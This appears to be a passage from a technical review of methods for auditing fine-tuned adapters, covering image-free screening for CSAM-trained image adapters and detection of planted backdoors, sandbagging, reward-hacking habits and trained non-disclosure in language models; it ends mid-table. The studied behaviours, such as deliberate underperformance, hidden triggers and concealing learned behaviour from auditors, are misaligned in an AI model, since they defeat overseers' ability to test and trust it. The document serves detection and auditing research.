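An auditor who suspects that an adapter produces CSAM can't use most of the tests described so far. Generative evaluation would mean trying to make the material, which is illegal in the United States and some other countries whatever the purpose. PAIA needs reference images of CSAM, which almost nobody may lawfully hold.

*Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how US rules divide the access needed to assess an adapter between organisations. Law enforcement is allowed to generate CSAM to test a model, but may lack the money or technical expertise. Reporting hotlines are allowed to store the material and train detection software on it, but not to test what a generative model can make. Hosts have the most adapters to check, but can usually obtain only hashes of known material.

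The obvious workarounds solve little of the problem. Matching files against hashes of known CSAM adapters finds only exact copies, and compiling the hashes can require visiting sites dedicated to child abuse. Existing techniques for extracting training images rely on prompting the model, which can itself generate illegal images. TokenScanner and the first stage of SCOPE don't generate images, but the words they return may mean nothing to a reviewer.

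*Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) proposes Gaussian probing as a way to determine what an adapter was trained to produce without producing any of it. The method measures activity inside the model while the adapter is loaded. The UK AI Security Institute's weight-space screen instead uses only the numbers in the adapter file. Both methods train a classifier on adapters whose content is known, then apply it to new ones.

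### What a classifier can learn by mistake

An earlier study shows the promise of this approach and its main danger, which is that accuracy can fall close to chance when the collection of adapters is small. Duszenko and Bielak (2025), in *Towards weight-space interpretation of Low-Rank Adapters for Diffusion Models*, released 100,000 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, each trained on 4 to 15 images from one of ten categories, such as dogs, cars or fruit. In their largest experiment, which used 50,000 adapters, a classifier that read all the weights identified the category 93% of the time. With 1,000 adapters, it was right 16% of the time, when guessing would give 10%.

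They also trained 160 adapters to test whether harmful content could be detected, half on sexually explicit anime and manga images and half on ordinary subjects. The best classifier was right 98% of the time. However, the explicit images were drawings, while the ordinary ones came from ImageNet, which is mostly photographs, so the classifier could have scored well by telling drawings from photographs. The adapters also all had the same rank and training settings, whereas these vary among adapters on a public host.

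Suriyakumar's team, whose members came from MIT, Boston University and the child-safety organisation Thorn, distinguishes three kinds of signal that a classifier might use:

- Development artefacts are traces of how someone trained the adapter, such as its rank, its learning rate or the size of the changes to the weights.
- Dataset identity is what the images in one collection have in common, such as a drawing style or the quality of the photographs.
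- Content signal comes from the harmful category itself and remains when the images and training settings change.

A classifier that relies on training artefacts can work well until makers change their habits. In a sample of about a thousand SDXL adapters from Civitai, Suriyakumar and colleagues found that the pornographic ones had a median rank of 64, compared with 32 for the others, and were typically trained at twice the learning rate. A classifier given only the size of the change in each layer performed about as well as one given a compressed copy of all the weights, so it was probably detecting how people train pornographic adapters rather than the pornography itself.

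### How Gaussian probing works

Gaussian probing starts with random noise, as ordinary image generation does, but uses no descriptive prompt. The software loads the adapter and runs the noise through 30 denoising steps. At each step, it records the activations of chosen layers in the network, which are the numbers those layers pass to later ones. It never sends the result to the decoder that would turn it into a picture.

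For one noise pattern ν, called a probe, the software averages the activations over the T steps:

H̄(Δ; ν) = (1/T) Σₜ H⁽ᵗ⁾(Δ; ν)

Δ is the adapter's change to the weights, and H⁽ᵗ⁾ is the list of activations at step t. The software then averages over m probes to get the adapter's fingerprint:

Φ(Δ) = (1/m) Σⱼ H̄(Δ; νⱼ)

For example, suppose the software records one number at each of two steps for two probes. If one probe gives 0.2 and 0.4 and the other gives 0.6 and 0.8, their averages are 0.3 and 0.7, and the fingerprint is the average of those, 0.5. A real fingerprint contains many such numbers. A linear classifier multiplies each one by a learned weight and adds the results to decide which group the adapter belongs to.

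Noise can reveal something about an adapter because every change to the weights has some effect on the network's calculations. For a small change, the effect on the activations is approximately

H⁽ᵗ⁾(Δ; ν) − H⁽ᵗ⁾(0; ν) ≈ Jₜ(ν) · vec(Δ)

where vec(Δ) lists all the weight changes in one column and Jₜ describes how sensitive the activations are to each of them. Large changes in weights that hardly affect the calculation therefore contribute little to the fingerprint. Two adapters that do the same thing should have similar fingerprints even if their ranks differ. The approximation is less exact for a strong adapter, so the formula gives a reason to expect the method to work but doesn't guarantee it.

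Other researchers have improved this kind of test by adjusting the probes until they separate the groups as well as possible. Suriyakumar and colleagues avoided this because the adjusted probes might steer a model towards producing CSAM, and searching for such probes might count as intent to produce it.

The method requires a lot of computing. With 512 probes and 30 steps, it runs the network 15,360 times for each adapter. Generating an ordinary picture in 30 steps takes about 60 runs, including those for the empty prompt, so checking one adapter takes about as much computing as generating 256 pictures. Checking 280 uploads a day would take as much as generating about 72,000 pictures a day. Fewer probes may be enough, since the team used only four with FLUX.1-dev, a much larger model.

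### Tests on pornographic and ordinary adapters

In a controlled study, Suriyakumar and colleagues trained 1,000 adapters on adult pornography and 1,000 on other images, including photographs of people, landscapes and art. They chose the rank, learning rate, number of images and other settings at random, so that these would not reveal which kind of images an adapter was trained on. They did this for Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and FLUX.1-dev. They then compared Gaussian probing with a classifier that took randomly compressed weights as input.

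Both methods separated the two groups almost perfectly when the training and test adapters came from the same image collections. In a harder test, the team left one pornographic and one ordinary collection out of the classifier's training, then tested it on adapters made from those. Gaussian probing did better on SDXL, but the compressed weights did better on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.

The researchers nevertheless prefer Gaussian probing because they believe it relies more on content. To test this, they trained classifiers to tell pairs of image collections apart. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX, classifiers using Gaussian probing could distinguish a pornographic collection from an ordinary one, but did little better than guessing when both were pornographic or both ordinary. Classifiers using the compressed weights could distinguish even two collections of the same kind. On SDXL, Gaussian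 probing also picked up some differences between collections of the same kind.

This comparison shows that the compressed weights contain information about the image collection, but not that the pornography classifier used it. A classifier that relied on recognising familiar collections should have done badly on unfamiliar ones, but the classifier using compressed weights did well on them.

The Civitai sample provides better evidence for Gaussian probing. Both methods separated pornographic adapters from others about equally well there, with AUROCs of 0.924 for Gaussian probing and 0.920 for the compressed weights. When the team altered the test adapters so that the size of their changes no longer helped to distinguish them, Gaussian probing scored 0.943 and the compressed weights fell to 0.832. The compressed weights had relied partly on this difference in size, which an adapter's maker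 could remove.

Results also depend on which parts of the model the software measures. In the controlled study on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the share of pornographic adapters detected rose by 28 percentage points when the software also measured the text encoder, because some adapters changed only that part of the model.

### The test on CSAM adapters

Suriyakumar and colleagues then tested whether Gaussian probing could distinguish CSAM adapters from pornographic and ordinary adapters from Civitai. Authorised organisations held the CSAM adapters throughout, and the researchers did not possess them or the images used to train them. The paper does not disclose where the adapters came from or how their content was verified, because that could help people find them.

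Gaussian probing detected every CSAM adapter tested. The last column of the table gives the highest miss rate consistent with finding no misses, at 95% confidence, calculated from the sample sizes.

| Base model | CSAM adapters | Missed | Probes per adapter | Highest compatible miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 0 | 512 | 15% |
| SDXL | 34 | 0 | 512 | 8% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 0 | 4 | 4% |

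The compressed weights did much worse, with AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.87 when CSAM adapters were involved. Each adapter's compressed weights are still a very long list of numbers, and the classifier had few CSAM adapters to learn from.

These limits apply only to new adapters that resemble the ones in the test. The researchers used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the collection into five parts and tests each part with a classifier trained on the other four. Each classifier was therefore trained and tested on CSAM adapters from the same collection. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, each was trained on about 13 CSAM adapters and tested on about four. If several of these adapters came from one maker, or if they all had something in common besides CSAM, the classifiers could have learned to recognise the maker's work or the shared feature instead.

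The pornographic and ordinary adapters came from Civitai, so an adapter's source might have been a clue to its category. The controlled study used only legal images, so it can't rule this out. A stronger test would use CSAM adapters from a source not used in training. Suriyakumar and colleagues present the results as evidence that the groups are separable in this data, and don't claim near-perfect detection on a working platform.

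The paper's main text gives the highest false alarm rates for FLUX, where the classifier labelled 4.21% of ordinary adapters and 1.90% of pornographic ones as CSAM. A figure caption puts the rate for ordinary adapters below 1% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, and the rate for pornographic adapters at 2–4%. Both could be correct if 1.90% was rounded up to 2% in the caption. The two FLUX figures may also have been swapped in the text, since it would be odd for ordinary adapters to resemble CSAM adapters more than pornographic ones do. In either case, the rate is at most about 4%, which could still mean many false accusations on a large hosting site.

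Some of the flagged pornographic adapters may not be false alarms. The researchers suggest that the adapters' makers could have included CSAM in the training images, and nobody could legally check this by generating pictures. *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, Zewe's article for MIT News, reports "100 percent accuracy", but this is only the share of CSAM adapters that the method caught.

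The classifier also only checks whether someone trained the adapter directly on CSAM. A model can combine things it learned separately. Kale and colleagues showed, with a harmless example, that models trained on separate pictures of blond people and people wearing glasses could generate blond people wearing glasses. Checking adapters one at a time would miss CSAM that a user makes this way.

### Screening the weights with harmless stand-ins

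The UK AI Security Institute's method, which Africa and colleagues call proxy supervision, uses no CSAM adapters, even for training. They train harmless adapters that differ in a property related to the illegal content, such as the apparent age of the people in the pictures. A classifier learns to recognise this property from the adapters' weights, and a host could then apply the classifier to uploads.

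The method uses u₁, the leading left singular vector of each weight change ΔW. In the simple model ΔW = γwaᵀ, u₁ points along w, the adapter's effect on the output, regardless of the strength γ or the cue a. For example, doubling every entry in ΔW doubles the singular value but doesn't change u₁.

For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the software takes u₁ from the W_V matrix in each of the 16 cross-attention layers. Five of these vectors have 320 numbers, five have 640 and six have 1,280, depending on the width of the layer. Joined end to end, they form a fingerprint of 12,480 numbers:

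5 × 320 + 5 × 640 + 6 × 1,280 = 12,480

A singular vector and its opposite describe the same direction, so the software also makes the signs consistent across adapters. An ordinary processor can do all of this without running the image model.

A real adapter rarely fits the simple model exactly. Let σ₁ and σ₂ be the two largest singular values of the change, and let ε be the size of a disturbance, such as noise left over from training. If ε is smaller than the gap σ₁ − σ₂, the angle θ by which the disturbance can turn u₁ satisfies

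sin θ ≤ ε / (σ₁ − σ₂ − ε)

For example, if σ₁ = 1.0, σ₂ = 0.4 and ε = 0.1, then sin θ is at most 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and the vector turns by less than 12 degrees. The fingerprint is therefore most reliable when an adapter has one dominant subject.

### How well the screen recognises harmless subjects

The main test used the 957 adapters in seven categories mentioned earlier. Of these, 300 were trained on computer-generated faces of adults, children or youths. The classifier separated the three age groups with an AUROC of 0.993. All the faces came from one collection, so differences between collections cannot explain the result.

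The classifier's AUROC was 0.976, averaged over the seven categories, with each tested against all the others. When it had to pick one category for each adapter, it was right about 76% of the time, averaged over categories. It often confused birds, scenes and textures with one another, but age was the easiest category to recognise.

Africa and colleagues checked whether the fingerprint reflected the subject or how they had trained the adapters. Classifiers predicted the rank, learning rate and optimiser (the rule for updating the weights) from the fingerprint about as well as guessing would. Replacing the captions with random ones made no real difference.

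Changing the source of the images did reduce performance. The researchers had trained adapters on bird images from two collections. A classifier trained on adapters from both collections recognised bird adapters with an AUROC of 0.957. When it was trained on adapters from one collection and tested on those from the other, the AUROC fell to between 0.77 and 0.85. The fingerprint clearly contains information about birds in general, but some of the original performance came from recognising the collection. A host would face this problem constantly, because uploaders choose their own images.

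A useful screen should also not flag adapters that have nothing to do with age. Africa and colleagues applied the age classifier to 627 harmless adapters of other subjects, and it never gave any age group a probability above 0.7. On average, the most likely group received a probability of 0.367, close to the 0.333 it would get if all three groups had equal probabilities. The false-positive rate at the 0.7 threshold is therefore probably below 0.5% for similar adapters.

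The classifier was just as unsure about 100 adapters of people, and the researchers take this as evidence that it responds to age and not simply to faces. But every person has an apparent age, so a classifier that recognised age in general should have been confident about many of these adapters. It may have learned to recognise age only in its own collection of faces. Testing it on children and adults from a different collection would help determine whether it did.

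The method also worked on other base models, although each needed its own classifier. For age, the AUROC was 0.987 on SDXL and 0.978 on FLUX.1-schnell. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, three training adapters per category were enough for an AUROC of about 0.87 across subjects, and 80 per category gave about 0.97.

### Hidden content and attempts to evade the screen

Africa and colleagues also trained 60 adapters that showed people of a certain age only in response to a trigger, and 60 that learned age openly. The AUROC for age was 1.00 for the open adapters and 0.83 for the hidden ones. Among the hidden adapters, it was 0.96 for children but only 0.68 for youths, and about 0.85 for adults, inferred from the average.

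The paper compares its AUROC of 0.83 with a chance level of 0.33, the probability of guessing one of three ages correctly. But guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 however many groups there are, and the team's control with shuffled labels scored 0.50. The result is still well above chance, though it is about two thirds of the way from guessing to perfect, rather than the three quarters that a baseline of 0.33 suggests.

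The test was also small, with about 20 hidden adapters per age group if the groups were equal. The researchers report results within the open group and within the hidden group, but not how well a classifier trained only on open adapters would recognise hidden ones, which is what a host would usually need.

The screen can detect content that makes up a minority of the training images. It distinguished adapters trained on 5–10% faces and otherwise unrelated pictures from adapters trained on no faces, with an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.88. In another test, 270 adapters were trained on different mixtures of adult and child pictures. The classifier's estimated probability of "child" rose steadily with the share of child pictures (rank correlation 0.94, where 1 means identical order). That probability passed 50% only when about 55% of the pictures showed children, so a host would need a lower threshold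 to catch smaller shares.

Simple changes to the weights, such as adding random noise or storing them at lower precision, had little effect on the age classifier. Its AUROC started at 0.992 and stayed at 0.97 or above in all the published tests. However, Africa and colleagues found two other evasion techniques that were moderately effective, and withheld the details to prevent their use. The published scores therefore overstate how well the screen would perform against a determined uploader.

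Suriyakumar and colleagues published results for one kind of evasion, which did not weaken Gaussian probing. They ask other researchers to report weaknesses privately before publishing them. Neither team has shown how well its method works against makers who can repeatedly test their adapters against the detector.

### Comparing and combining the two methods

Africa and colleagues ran both methods on their own harmless adapters. The table also shows what each method needs and what the two teams have tested it on.

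| | Gaussian probing | Weight-space screen |
|---|---|---|
| Needs to run the base model | Yes | No |
| Training examples for detecting CSAM | Real CSAM adapters | Harmless stand-ins |
| CSAM adapters in published tests | 126 | None |
| AUROC for age | 0.967 | 0.993 |
| AUROC for animal genus | 0.860 | 0.987 |
| AUROC for seven categories | 0.986 | 0.976 |

The comparison probably understates how well Gaussian probing works. Africa's team took activations from one part of the network, while Suriyakumar and colleagues combined several layers because single layers gave worse results. The poor performance of compressed weights on CSAM adapters also does not count against the weight-space screen, because the screen uses a few directions instead of all the weights and ignores their size.

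The two methods make different mistakes. Gaussian probing was better at recognising birds, scenes and textures, while the weight-space screen was better at age, animal genus, objects and land cover. On 860 adapters with results from both, combining the methods raised the AUROC to between 0.993 and 0.995. The share of adapters assigned to the right category, averaged over categories, improved more clearly, from 74% for the weight-space screen and 82% for Gaussian probing to 88–90% for the combinations. One of the simplest combinations averaged the two classifiers' probabilities.

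The methods will probably complement each other on real uploads too. The weight-space screen examines what an adapter would add to the output, whether or not its trigger is present. Gaussian probing supplies no trigger, so content tied closely to one might have little effect on the activations. Suriyakumar and colleagues do not report testing this. However, Gaussian probing can capture the effects of parts of the model that the weight-space screen doesn't examine. Africa and colleagues did not test their screen on the text encoder.

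A host could run the weight-space screen, which takes little computing, on every upload and use Gaussian probing only on the adapters that look suspicious. This would save computing, but any adapter the screen missed would never be probed. Running both on every upload would catch more but take much more computing. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (Budd, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining several image-free checks of a model's weights and internal behaviour, but leaves controlled experiments to future work.

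Gaussian probing may also raise a legal question that the weight-space screen avoids. Africa and colleagues say their version runs a full denoising trajectory, which would leave a finished latent that a decoder could turn into a picture in one pass. But Suriyakumar told Zewe that the MIT team never runs the model to the end. A host would need legal advice on where the process has to stop.

### From the stand-in to the real target

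Nobody has published a test of the weight-space screen on a CSAM adapter. The age classifier was trained on portraits of children and adults, so if it works as intended, it will also flag many adapters that parents make of their own children and that illustrators make of child characters. A host would need further evidence of sexual content before treating a flag as a reason to suspect CSAM.

It could train a separate classifier on adapters of legal adult pornography and look for files that both classifiers flag. This is plausible because classifiers can detect traces of both age and pornography in adapters. However, an adapter trained on images that combine the two may not look like the sum of a portrait adapter and a pornographic one. The sexual content could dominate the leading direction and leave little sign of age, or the combination could produce a direction unlike either. Africa and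 colleagues acknowledge that their results on harmless adapters don't guarantee that the method will work on CSAM adapters.

The test adapters were also simpler than many real uploads, since most had learned a single subject. Users of public hosts combine subjects, fine-tune adapters again and merge them with others, and any of these changes could alter the leading direction.

The 126 adapters from the Gaussian probing study could be used to test directly whether a weight-space screen trained on legal stand-ins also detects CSAM adapters. The organisations that hold them could train the screen only on harmless and legal adult adapters, fix its thresholds in advance, and then run it on the CSAM adapters. They should also include ordinary adapters of children and adapters of adult pornography, because the screen is most likely to flag those wrongly. The screen needs neither generated pictures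 nor a graphics processor, so the test would be cheap for an organisation that already has lawful access to the files.

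## Can hidden behaviour in fine-tuned language models be found in similar ways?

Once an auditor finds the right prompt for an image adapter, a few pictures usually show what it contains. Fine-tuning can give a language model a hidden disposition, such as a bias, a false belief, a readiness to help with harmful requests or a reaction to a trigger. But one reply seldom reveals it, because the model may act on it only with certain users or topics, and only some of the time.

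Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difficulty in *AuditBench*, for which they built 56 test models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. One behaviour is to give only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at the AI company Anthropic while treating everyone else normally, so a reviewer who never claims to work there will see nothing odd.

An auditor can ask a language model what it learned, which is impossible with an image model. Many of the AuditBench models described their planted behaviour when asked, until the researchers trained them not to. An uploader could train a model the same way, so a denial is weak evidence that the model has no hidden behaviour.

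Language adapters, like the image adapters that Qiu and colleagues studied, respond only to inputs that overlap with their input directions, so ordinary conversation may never trigger the hidden behaviour.

### Reading the weights

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, tried to detect backdoors without running the model. A backdoor is often a simple rule, such as writing a certain word whenever a trigger appears. They expected such a rule to concentrate the weight change ΔW in a few directions.

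Their detector examines the four attention matrices in one layer. For each matrix, it calculates the largest singular value, the overall size of the change, how evenly the singular values are spread, and whether a few entries are much larger than the rest. It also calculates the share of the largest singular value:

E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ)

For example, singular values of 8, 1 and 1 give a share of 0.8, while 4, 3 and 3 give 0.4. A simple classifier then combines the resulting 20 numbers into one score.

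The team trained a separate detector for each of three small language models, using 400 harmless and 100 backdoored adapters. Each detector then correctly classified all 50 new adapters of each kind. Because each test included only 50 backdoored adapters, a detector's true miss rate could still be as high as about 6%.

The test was also narrow. The training and test adapters had the same two kinds of trigger. None of the harmless adapters had learned an innocent response to a particular word, which is probably the case most easily mistaken for a backdoor. The researchers assume that the attacker is not trying to evade the detector, and leave open how well it would work against one who is.

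The team could partly read what strong backdoors were meant to produce. For one of the three models, they translated the leading output direction into a ranked list of 20 words and looked for the backdoor's intended word. When 5% of the training examples contained the backdoor, the word's average rank was 4.75. At 1%, the word was usually missing from the list, although the detector still flagged those adapters.

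Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, studied a broader disposition. He made 38 adapters for one small Llama model, some of them by preference training, which shows the model pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely. He reversed the preferences so that eight adapters learned to favour harmful answers and six unhelpful ones. The eight that learned to favour harmful answers complied with 26.6% of harmful requests on average, compared with 11.2% for harmless adapters.

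A classifier using the singular values and directions separated harmless from altered adapters with an AUROC of 1.00. However, Paul had made the harmless adapters by training on example answers and most of the altered ones by preference training. The classifier may have detected this difference in training method, which Suriyakumar and colleagues would call a development artefact.

Comparing the two preference-trained groups avoids that problem. The AUROC was again 1.00, but the test set contained only five adapters. If three were of one kind and two of the other, random scores would rank them perfectly one time in ten. A second analysis, which used no labels, gives better evidence: the largest source of variation among the preference-trained adapters separated the two groups completely. But the two groups were trained on different conversations, so the weights may reflect the dataset as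 well as the aim.

The classifier failed on adapters made by another method, which writes a direction calculated from the model's activations straight into the weights. It gave all of them lower risk scores than every preference-trained adapter, for an AUROC of 0.00. These adapters also made the model produce incoherent text, so they may have been faulty. Still, the result gives a host no reason to trust such a screen on adapters made by methods missing from the screen's training data.

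### Comparing activations before and after fine-tuning

A host that has the base model can also compare how the two models process the same text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this with 10,000 passages unrelated to the fine-tuning. They recorded the activations h in a middle layer for the first five tokens and calculated the average difference at each position j:

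δⱼ = mean [ hⱼ(fine-tuned) − hⱼ(base) ]

Differences that depend on a particular passage tend to cancel out. What remains is whatever fine-tuning adds to the processing of almost any text.

The researchers turned δ into words in two ways. First, they inserted it into the model's calculations and recorded which words the model then predicted. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the top word was "Culinary". Second, they added a multiple of δ to the activations while the model was writing. When they asked the same model for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about a method for baking cakes.

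An AI agent based on GPT-5 then used these clues to work out what each of 33 models had been fine-tuned for. Twenty models had learned false facts, six gave bad medical, financial or sports advice, six played a game about a secret word, and one had learned to prefer cats.

| What the agent had | Identified the broad aim | Identified most details |
|---|---|---|
| Clues and 5 test prompts | 91% | 30% |
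| Clues only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 test prompts, no clues | 39% | 1% |

The model that preferred cats had learned this preference from training data that contained only number sequences. Reading that data would not have revealed the preference, but the agent identified it from the activation clues alone.

Minder and colleagues think the traces come from overfitting. If every training document is about baking, the model can reduce its error by favouring baking in every context. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned models' activations along δ with those of the base model. The fine-tuned models got worse at predicting their training documents, and two of the three got better at predicting unrelated text.

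This explanation also implies that the method has limits. The traces mostly disappeared when the training data included enough unrelated text, and fine-tuning on varied conversations left little or no trace. Specialised models with more realistic training data fell in between. The 91% result therefore applies to models with a single, narrow theme. Also, none of the 33 models hid its behaviour behind a secret trigger. In principle, a behaviour that changes nothing until its trigger appears would leave no trace in unrelated text.

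### Training a model to describe what it learned

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own fine-tuning. They first made 4,760 small adapters, each of which caused the model to bring up one topic, such as American basketball, when a message began with a secret code. They then loaded the describing adapter alongside each of 4,660 of these and trained it to make the model answer "What topic were you trained on?" correctly. Only the describing adapter changed during this training, so it had to learn a way of answering that worked across thousands of models.

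Another language model gave scores from 1 to 5 to the answers for the 100 adapters held back for testing. For one base model, the average was 4.76 with the describing adapter and 1.21 without it. The average stayed above 4.5 for kinds of trigger that had not appeared in training.

However, the method could not find the triggers. When Goel and colleagues trained a describing adapter to report the secret trigger code instead of the topic, it was right in none of 100 cases on any of the five base models they tried. They suggest that triggers are harder to report because the model must work backwards from a reaction to its cause, whereas to report a topic it only has to activate something it has learned.

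The describing adapter also worked only for the kind of content it was trained on. An adapter trained on hidden topics scored 1.25, barely above the minimum, on models that had learned a news story.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) achieved much wider coverage with a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and more varied examples. They built nearly 700 models in eight categories, including backdoors, odd habits and harmful role-play, and trained their main introspection adapter on six of the categories. A second stage of training rewarded accurate descriptions over invented ones.

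The introspection adapter then produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 AuditBench models, which had been trained by other methods and taught not to disclose their behaviour. This figure overstates the adapter's practical value, because an auditor also receives wrong descriptions and doesn't know which ones are correct. Shenoy and colleagues report a high false positive rate. When they applied the adapter to models without the behaviours it had learned to report, it tended to describe some of those behaviours anyway.

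Sandbagging means performing below one's real ability on a test. In one experiment, the adapter reported sandbagging in 33.0% of answers from two models that sandbagged and in 15.8% of answers from models with other planted behaviours. It did not describe the specific form of sandbagging the two models had learned.

Shenoy and colleagues also tested nine models that answered harmful requests if the requests were encrypted. The models' training data was either harmless or unreadable without the cipher, so data that passes a screen can still produce an unsafe model. The introspection adapter, with software that condensed its answers into five guesses, identified the loss of safeguards in 57.8% of runs but never mentioned encryption.

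Another model had learned dozens of habits for exploiting flaws in the scoring system used to train it. With the adapter, the model revealed 16 of 52 such habits, up from two, but never the goal that connected them. An auditor could therefore find several of the habits and still miss what caused them.

Building an introspection adapter takes hundreds of specially trained models, and the work has to be repeated for each base model. Applying the finished adapter to another upload takes little work, so the method suits a host with many uploaded adapters for a few popular base models.

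### Testing for a behaviour the auditor already suspects

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, developed a test for a behaviour that the auditor can name, much as PAIA does for a suspected face. The auditor fine-tunes the model on open examples of the behaviour but allows only a small, random fraction p of the trainable weights to change. A model that already has the behaviour should need less training to show it everywhere. The result is

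R = score after training a fraction p / score after training all the weights

If the fraction is too small, no model learns the behaviour, and if it is too large, every model does and the difference disappears. Kane and colleagues mostly found useful results between 3% and 25%.

One test used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a public model that sometimes falsely claims to have run code. Earlier researchers had needed a large automated search to find prompts that caused this. With 5% of the adapter's weights trainable, R was 0.64 for false claims about running code and 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which the earlier search had found.

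The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from their base model, using examples related but not identical to the planted behaviours. Kane and colleagues chose models that showed their behaviour clearly, so harder cases remain untested. They also have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit. To use the method, an auditor needs an initial suspicion and something to compare the result against, such as a similar model or several unrelated behaviours.

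### How often blind searches succeed

In a blind auditing exercise, people or programs search a model without knowing what someone has planted in it. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an early exercise from 2025 in which three of four human teams found a hidden objective.

Searchers did much worse in a later exercise at the UK AI Security Institute. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged on some tests. The other three did not sandbag but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team of three or four people tried to work out which models were sandbagging.

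The second team had 160 person-hours and access to the models' answers and internal activations, but classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagger and flagged all three honest models. In another 80 person-hours, when they could also train the models, they got two of five right, fewer than the two and a half expected from random guessing.

Training gave the team its most useful evidence. Training on a single worked example from a test restored the sandbagging models' full performance on that test. However, training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose. Five models and one team are also too few to estimate a general success rate.

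AuditBench replaces the human team with an AI investigator, so researchers can repeat the search many times. The investigator always has ordinary chat access, and the table shows its results with one extra tool. The last two results come from Shenoy and colleagues and the others from Sheshadri and colleagues.

| Access in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
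| Many prompts that make the model continue plain text | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make it write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many prompts that supply the start of its answer | 51.6% |
| Activations changed to encourage honesty | 22.3% |
| Best existing tool that uses the model's internals | 44% |
| Introspection adapter | 59% |

Access to a model's internals did not guarantee a better search. Changing the activations to encourage honesty often made models admit to faults they didn't have, which wasted the investigator's time. In other cases, the investigator had the right clue but drew the wrong conclusion. The most successful tools that used only prompts had a second language model write many varied prompts, because the investigator used the same techniques poorly on its own.

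Shenoy and colleagues describe the introspection adapter as clearly better than earlier tools and report 53% for the next best. The AuditBench paper reports 58.0% for its best tool, which would reduce the adapter's lead to one percentage point.

These rates are also generous because a run counted as a success if any of the investigator's ten guesses about the model was right. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark does not measure how often the investigator would wrongly flag a harmless one. Taylor and colleagues' exercise, which did include harmless models, suggests that false positives could be a serious problem.

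How the models were trained affected the investigator's success as much as which tool it used. Across all the tools in the AuditBench paper, its average success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models, which had learned their hidden behaviour from documents describing it. The rate fell to 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against disclosure. No tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points for the hardest group.

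### What carries over from image adapters

Weights reveal something about training in both kinds of model. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, used one method to read both. They start from the fact that different pairs of matrices can produce the same adapter. For any invertible matrix G,

(BG)(G⁻¹A) = BA = ΔW

A classifier that reads B and A directly can therefore treat identical changes as different. Han and colleagues avoid this by using the singular value decomposition of ΔW. On image adapters trained on faces, their method recognised attributes of the training images with an AUROC of 0.90, while a simple network that read B and A directly scored 0.52.

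The same method scored 0.74 for the traits of birds and only 0.61 for the emotions in the texts used to train language adapters. This is a loose comparison, because the emotions may be harder to tell apart. The method worked well on another set of language adapters, predicting their scores on a science test with a correlation of 0.99.

Weight-space screening is weak on images from a new source, and methods for text models have a similar weakness. Paul's classifier failed on adapters made in a new way, and Goel and colleagues' describing adapter failed on a new kind of content. Hosts would need to test any screen on uploads that differ from its training examples in both respects.

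Probing with uninformative input also works for both image and language models. Gaussian probing uses random noise, while Minder and colleagues used unrelated text. The clues Minder and colleagues found usually pointed to the purpose of the fine-tuning, whereas DriftScope's lists of affected words for image models rarely did. The language models' narrow training data may explain much of this success, so a typical language adapter may not yield such informative clues.

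The method for finding triggers in image adapters has not carried over to language models. TokenScanner could usually find part of an image adapter's trigger by trying every token in the vocabulary one at a time. A language model's trigger can be a combination of words, a topic or a type of user, and there are far too many of these to try.

Confirming a suspicion also takes more work with text. Suppose an introspection adapter reports that a model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, which is one of the AuditBench behaviours. If 10% of the model's answers show the bias, compared with 5% of the base model's, an auditor would need about 430 answers from each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Someone would also have to judge whether each of those 860 answers was biased.

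## What does a flag prove, and what does a clean result prove?

Suppose a test flags an adapter for depicting a certain actress. A host could read the flag as support for any of four claims:

- The adapter can produce pictures of her.
- Its maker trained it on pictures of her.
- The maker intended it to depict her.
- The maker hid this from the host and its users.

These claims need different evidence, and none follows from the one before it. An adapter may produce a celebrity's likeness because the base model could already do so. A maker may train on someone by accident because she appears in the background of a few images. A maker who intends to depict someone may say so openly.

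Models can also combine things they learned separately. Kale and colleagues trained a model on 4,000 pictures of blond people and 1,000 separate pictures of people wearing glasses. Without steering, the model combined the two in about 1.5% of its pictures. In a similar test with black hair, the researchers steered the model towards the combination, and 250 pictures of glasses were enough for it to succeed more than 25% of the time. A finding that a model "can produce" something therefore means little unless the auditor also states how hard they tried and which base model and settings they used.

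Deliberate hiding is the hardest claim to support. Suriyakumar and colleagues point out that creators supply the adult-content labels on hosting platforms, and that many adapters labelled safe for work specialise in sexual content. Because wrong labels are so common, one wrong label is weak evidence of its creator's motives.

The table shows how far each kind of evidence supports each claim about some content X.

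| Evidence | Can produce X | Maker trained it on X | Maker intended X | Maker hid X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
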